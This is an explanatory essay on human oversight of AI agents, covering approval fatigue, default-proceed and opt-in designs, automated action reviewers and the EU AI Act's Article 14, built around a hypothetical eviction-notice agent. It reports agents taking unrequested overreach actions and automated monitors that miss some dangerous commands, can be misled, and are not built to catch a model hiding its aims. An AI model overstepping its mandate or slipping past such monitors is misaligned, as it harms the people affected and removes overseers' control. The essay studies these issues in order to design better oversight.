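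Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the result holds outside the test, but people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

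People don't approve everything so readily. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they show that the same people will disagree with an agent when it asks about something they have a view on. Dana's equivalent would be a proposal at the start of the month to send a notice to everyone whose records show two months of arrears. Dana could object that the records omit misdirected payments, and that objection might protect more tenants than reading forty letters would.

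However, approving a plan can't replace checking what the agent then does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent's actions depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. A single catch rate for everybody therefore leaves out a good deal of variation. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. For example, an agent that inferred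 from Dana's last forty clicks that Dana likes evictions would be treating what was mostly boredom as a preference.

### What users do to avoid the prompts

Prompts can also lead people to stop requiring approval. Giri and Raina found that 13.4 per cent of Kiro's command-line sessions began with approvals turned off entirely. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions began that way. About half of the active users of its command-line version had also written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

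Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, saw the same thing inside OpenAI. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files but change only some of them, and it has to ask before doing anything outside. A sizeable minority of staff had told it to allow every command beginning with "python", which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that friction meant to improve security can reduce it.

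If a strict approval requirement leads a quarter of overseers to switch it off, a designer should compare a moderate form of default-proceed with a system that leaves that quarter with no oversight at all. This argument is weaker where overseers can't change the settings, and a landlord could easily prevent Dana from changing them. Dana could then escape the prompts only by clicking faster.

### Three permission designs

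If too many prompts cause reflex approval, sending fewer should make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is one of the few tests of this with people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

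One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
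|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, although they saw far fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and their rules allowed the other 15.

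The high approval rate is partly a selection effect, because people who wrote "never" didn't see those prompts. Selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already protected themselves, though the study didn't test this.

The results give little evidence that fewer prompts produce more careful answers. People in the automated review group had only ten decisions to make, and the model had picked out every case of overreach for them, yet they blocked slightly less than the people who answered all eighteen.

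The study has limits. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the automated review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. An action outside the assigned task isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, for example, and many people would be glad of that call. With only 18 actions in about two minutes, participants had little time to grow tired. None of the three designs gave people a veto window, so the study shows how people behave when asked but not whether they would behave better under default-proceed.

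There is a more basic reason to doubt that default-proceed saves attention for what matters. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If Dana sees only the ten strangest notices a day, Dana may lose a sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Dana might preserve that sense by reading a dozen ordinary notices properly each week, but not by clicking through four hundred.

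Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt about 9 per cent of its steps and new users about 5 per cent, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This is encouraging for default-proceed, although nobody knows how many of the other steps should have been interrupted. In a separate measurement, 87 per cent of actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, against 67 per cent in complex ones, so people seem to oversee less of the work when mistakes would be harder to spot.

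### When software does the reviewing

Companies have responded to approval fatigue by having a second program review the AI's actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar system for Codex. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing program allowed 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to do 4 of the 7, and the remaining 3 went to the user.

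In that example, no person considered the 713 actions before they happened, so it would be misleading to say that the user let them go ahead in the way Dana lets the notice go in Tolerated, where Dana has read the proposal and can stop it. The arrangement is formally a kind of default-proceed, because the user might have been able to interrupt. But its purpose is to let people leave the agent alone for hours, so someone who does that isn't neglecting anything they are supposed to do, and often no human omits anything at the time.

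Auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, but its checks still fail sometimes, so it doesn't make the overseer unnecessary. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses, the check missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues found that people could mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that the reviewer isn't designed to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims.

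These programs would also be poor at catching the mistake in Dana's case. They look for actions that are dangerous or that go beyond what the user wanted. The landlord wanted notices sent to tenants in arrears, the records show arrears, and the notice is correctly worded. A reviewer working from the same records would probably approve it, because the error is in the records. So a high score on catching dangerous commands is almost no evidence of how many false eviction notices the same program would stop. Comparing the rent ledger with the bank's own statements could catch the error, and would cost the landlord very little.

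If the tenant has a right to have a person review the notice, automated review doesn't satisfy it, however accurate the program is. A tenant may reasonably want someone who can hear an explanation and make an exception, even if that person would catch fewer errors. A test of how many errors a reviewer catches doesn't measure that ability.

### Who answers for the default

When nobody considers an individual action, responsibility for it moves to the people who chose not to require anyone to do so. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the deployer, the organisation that configures an agent and sets its policies, "assumes operational responsibility". The landlord is the deployer of the eviction agent. Surapani and colleagues also want every significant action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person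 delegated and to be open to challenge afterwards.

Dana, who lets a single notice go out, may know the tenant's name and history but not how often the agent is wrong. The landlord, who sets the default, doesn't know which tenant will get a false notice but can learn from an audit that about six in every thousand proposals will do harm. Someone who chooses a design using such a figure can't claim the harm was unforeseeable just because the victim was unknown.

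The landlord sets the default before any particular proposal exists, so under McMahan's account this might be merely allowing harm, like switching off the gate in advance. It seems wrong to let the landlord rely on this. The landlord started the agent, profits from it and can change the setting at any time. Each of these would be a reason to hold the landlord responsible for the results, even if the landlord had only allowed them.

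Several people usually help determine a default, so each can easily shift responsibility for it to another. Anthropic made auto mode the default for some users, left administrators of large organisations to choose for theirs, and tells people how to switch it off. The vendor can therefore say that the customer was free to change the setting, the administrator can say the same of each user, and the user can say that the vendor recommended it. All three statements may be true. A user who starts a new session without changing the setting has agreed to let the AI proceed by default only in the sense of leaving a default setting in place, which is weak evidence of a choice.

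A sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party knew and could change. The vendor knows how often its check fails. The landlord knows what an eviction notice does to a tenant and which payments the records leave out. Dana knows none of this unless told. On this view, the vendor should answer for overstating the check's accuracy, the landlord for using it on evictions without access to the bank statements, and Dana for ignoring a warning that actually arrived.

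A landlord who measured the alternatives and picked the design that protected tenants best could fairly defend that choice by saying that any design lets some mistakes through. The same defence would be weak if the landlord learned that managers caught one mistake in seven but kept the approval prompt because it put a manager's name on file. That landlord would also be answerable for making the manager what Htin calls a liability sponge.

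### Two requirements in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a version of each design. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A default-proceed system with a working button could satisfy this, since the paragraph requires that overseers be able to intervene, not that they give approval. But the button isn't enough if Dana has no way to interpret what the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

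Paragraph 5 is much stricter but covers much less. It requires opt-in approval when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate in police, border, migration and asylum work, the areas where a false match could do the most damage.

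This rule lets one attentive person stop a mistake. In the earlier arrangement, Dana and Lee both had to object before the agent would cancel a notice, so one inattentive manager could let a mistake through. Suppose two people independently consider 80 per cent of proposals and spot nine in ten of the harmful ones they consider. If neither confirms anything unread, both will wrongly confirm a harmful proposal 0.64 per cent of the time, or about 0.13 of the 20 harmful proposals. Even if both confirm everything they haven't read, about 1.6 get through, compared with 5.6 when one person confirms alone.

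The protection also delays good proposals. Without reflex approval, a good proposal goes ahead only if both people consider it, so about 353 of the 980 good ones would have to wait. The protection also depends on the two people judging independently. If the second confirms whatever the first has confirmed, the figure goes back to 5.6, which is presumably why the Act requires them to verify the match separately.

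The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. They may not cover Dana's agent anyway. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Act doesn't define "agent", and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that writes to private tenants about arrears may not be.

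### Sorting actions by what people can undo

Huang and Zhou describe sorting actions partly by how easily someone could undo them, which avoids the need for a single default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a version of this in which the reviewing program approves low-risk actions, but approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authority for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

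This is attractive because irreversible actions seem to be rare. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of a report by Anthropic, states that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions could not be undone. At that rate, an overseer would get 8 prompts per thousand actions, and spending ten minutes on each would take 80 minutes. However, about half of the actions counted were software engineering, where people keep old versions of their work. Gu-log's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and Dana's agent mostly sends letters.

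Reversibility can be hard to judge. A programmer might label an eviction notice reversible because the landlord can withdraw it, but the tenant may already have started packing. An agent that reads someone's private messages changes nothing, but the reading can't be undone. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer to users which actions they could undo. Software also makes mistakes when sorting actions. When Yan had a language model sort agents' tools by their consequences, a rule forbidding a category failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that belonged in it.

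Waiting can also have irreversible effects, as it could with the urgent gas repair, whereas an unnecessary visit from an engineer costs only a call-out fee. A good scheme therefore has to account for the consequences of wrongly delaying an action as well as those of wrongly going ahead with it.

| | Delay does little lasting harm | Delay can do lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| People can easily undo the action | Default-proceed, with a sample checked afterwards (a rent reminder) | Default-proceed, starting at once (an urgent gas repair) |
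| People can't easily undo the action | Opt-in approval (an eviction notice) | Opt-in approval, with a deputy on call (cutting off a flat's electricity after a report of sparks) |

The last of these is the hardest, because neither default is safe. Opt-in approval is reasonable there only if someone who knows enough to answer quickly is always available. If the landlord won't pay for that, the agent may have to act alone, and the landlord should decide this in advance rather than let it depend on whether a manager is awake.

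Sorting by consequences favours opt-in approval for eviction notices, since a correct notice can usually wait a day and a false one does real damage. But Anthropic's test suggests that an Approve button could offer tenants little protection if Dana has to press it four hundred times a day. The landlord could automatically hold any notice where the ledger and the bank statements disagree, show Dana the disagreement beside the button, and occasionally include a notice known to be wrong to see whether she stops it. These planted notices would have to be harmless if approved, as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were. If Dana misses most of them, her approvals mean little, and the landlord should cut the number of notices or give the work to more people.
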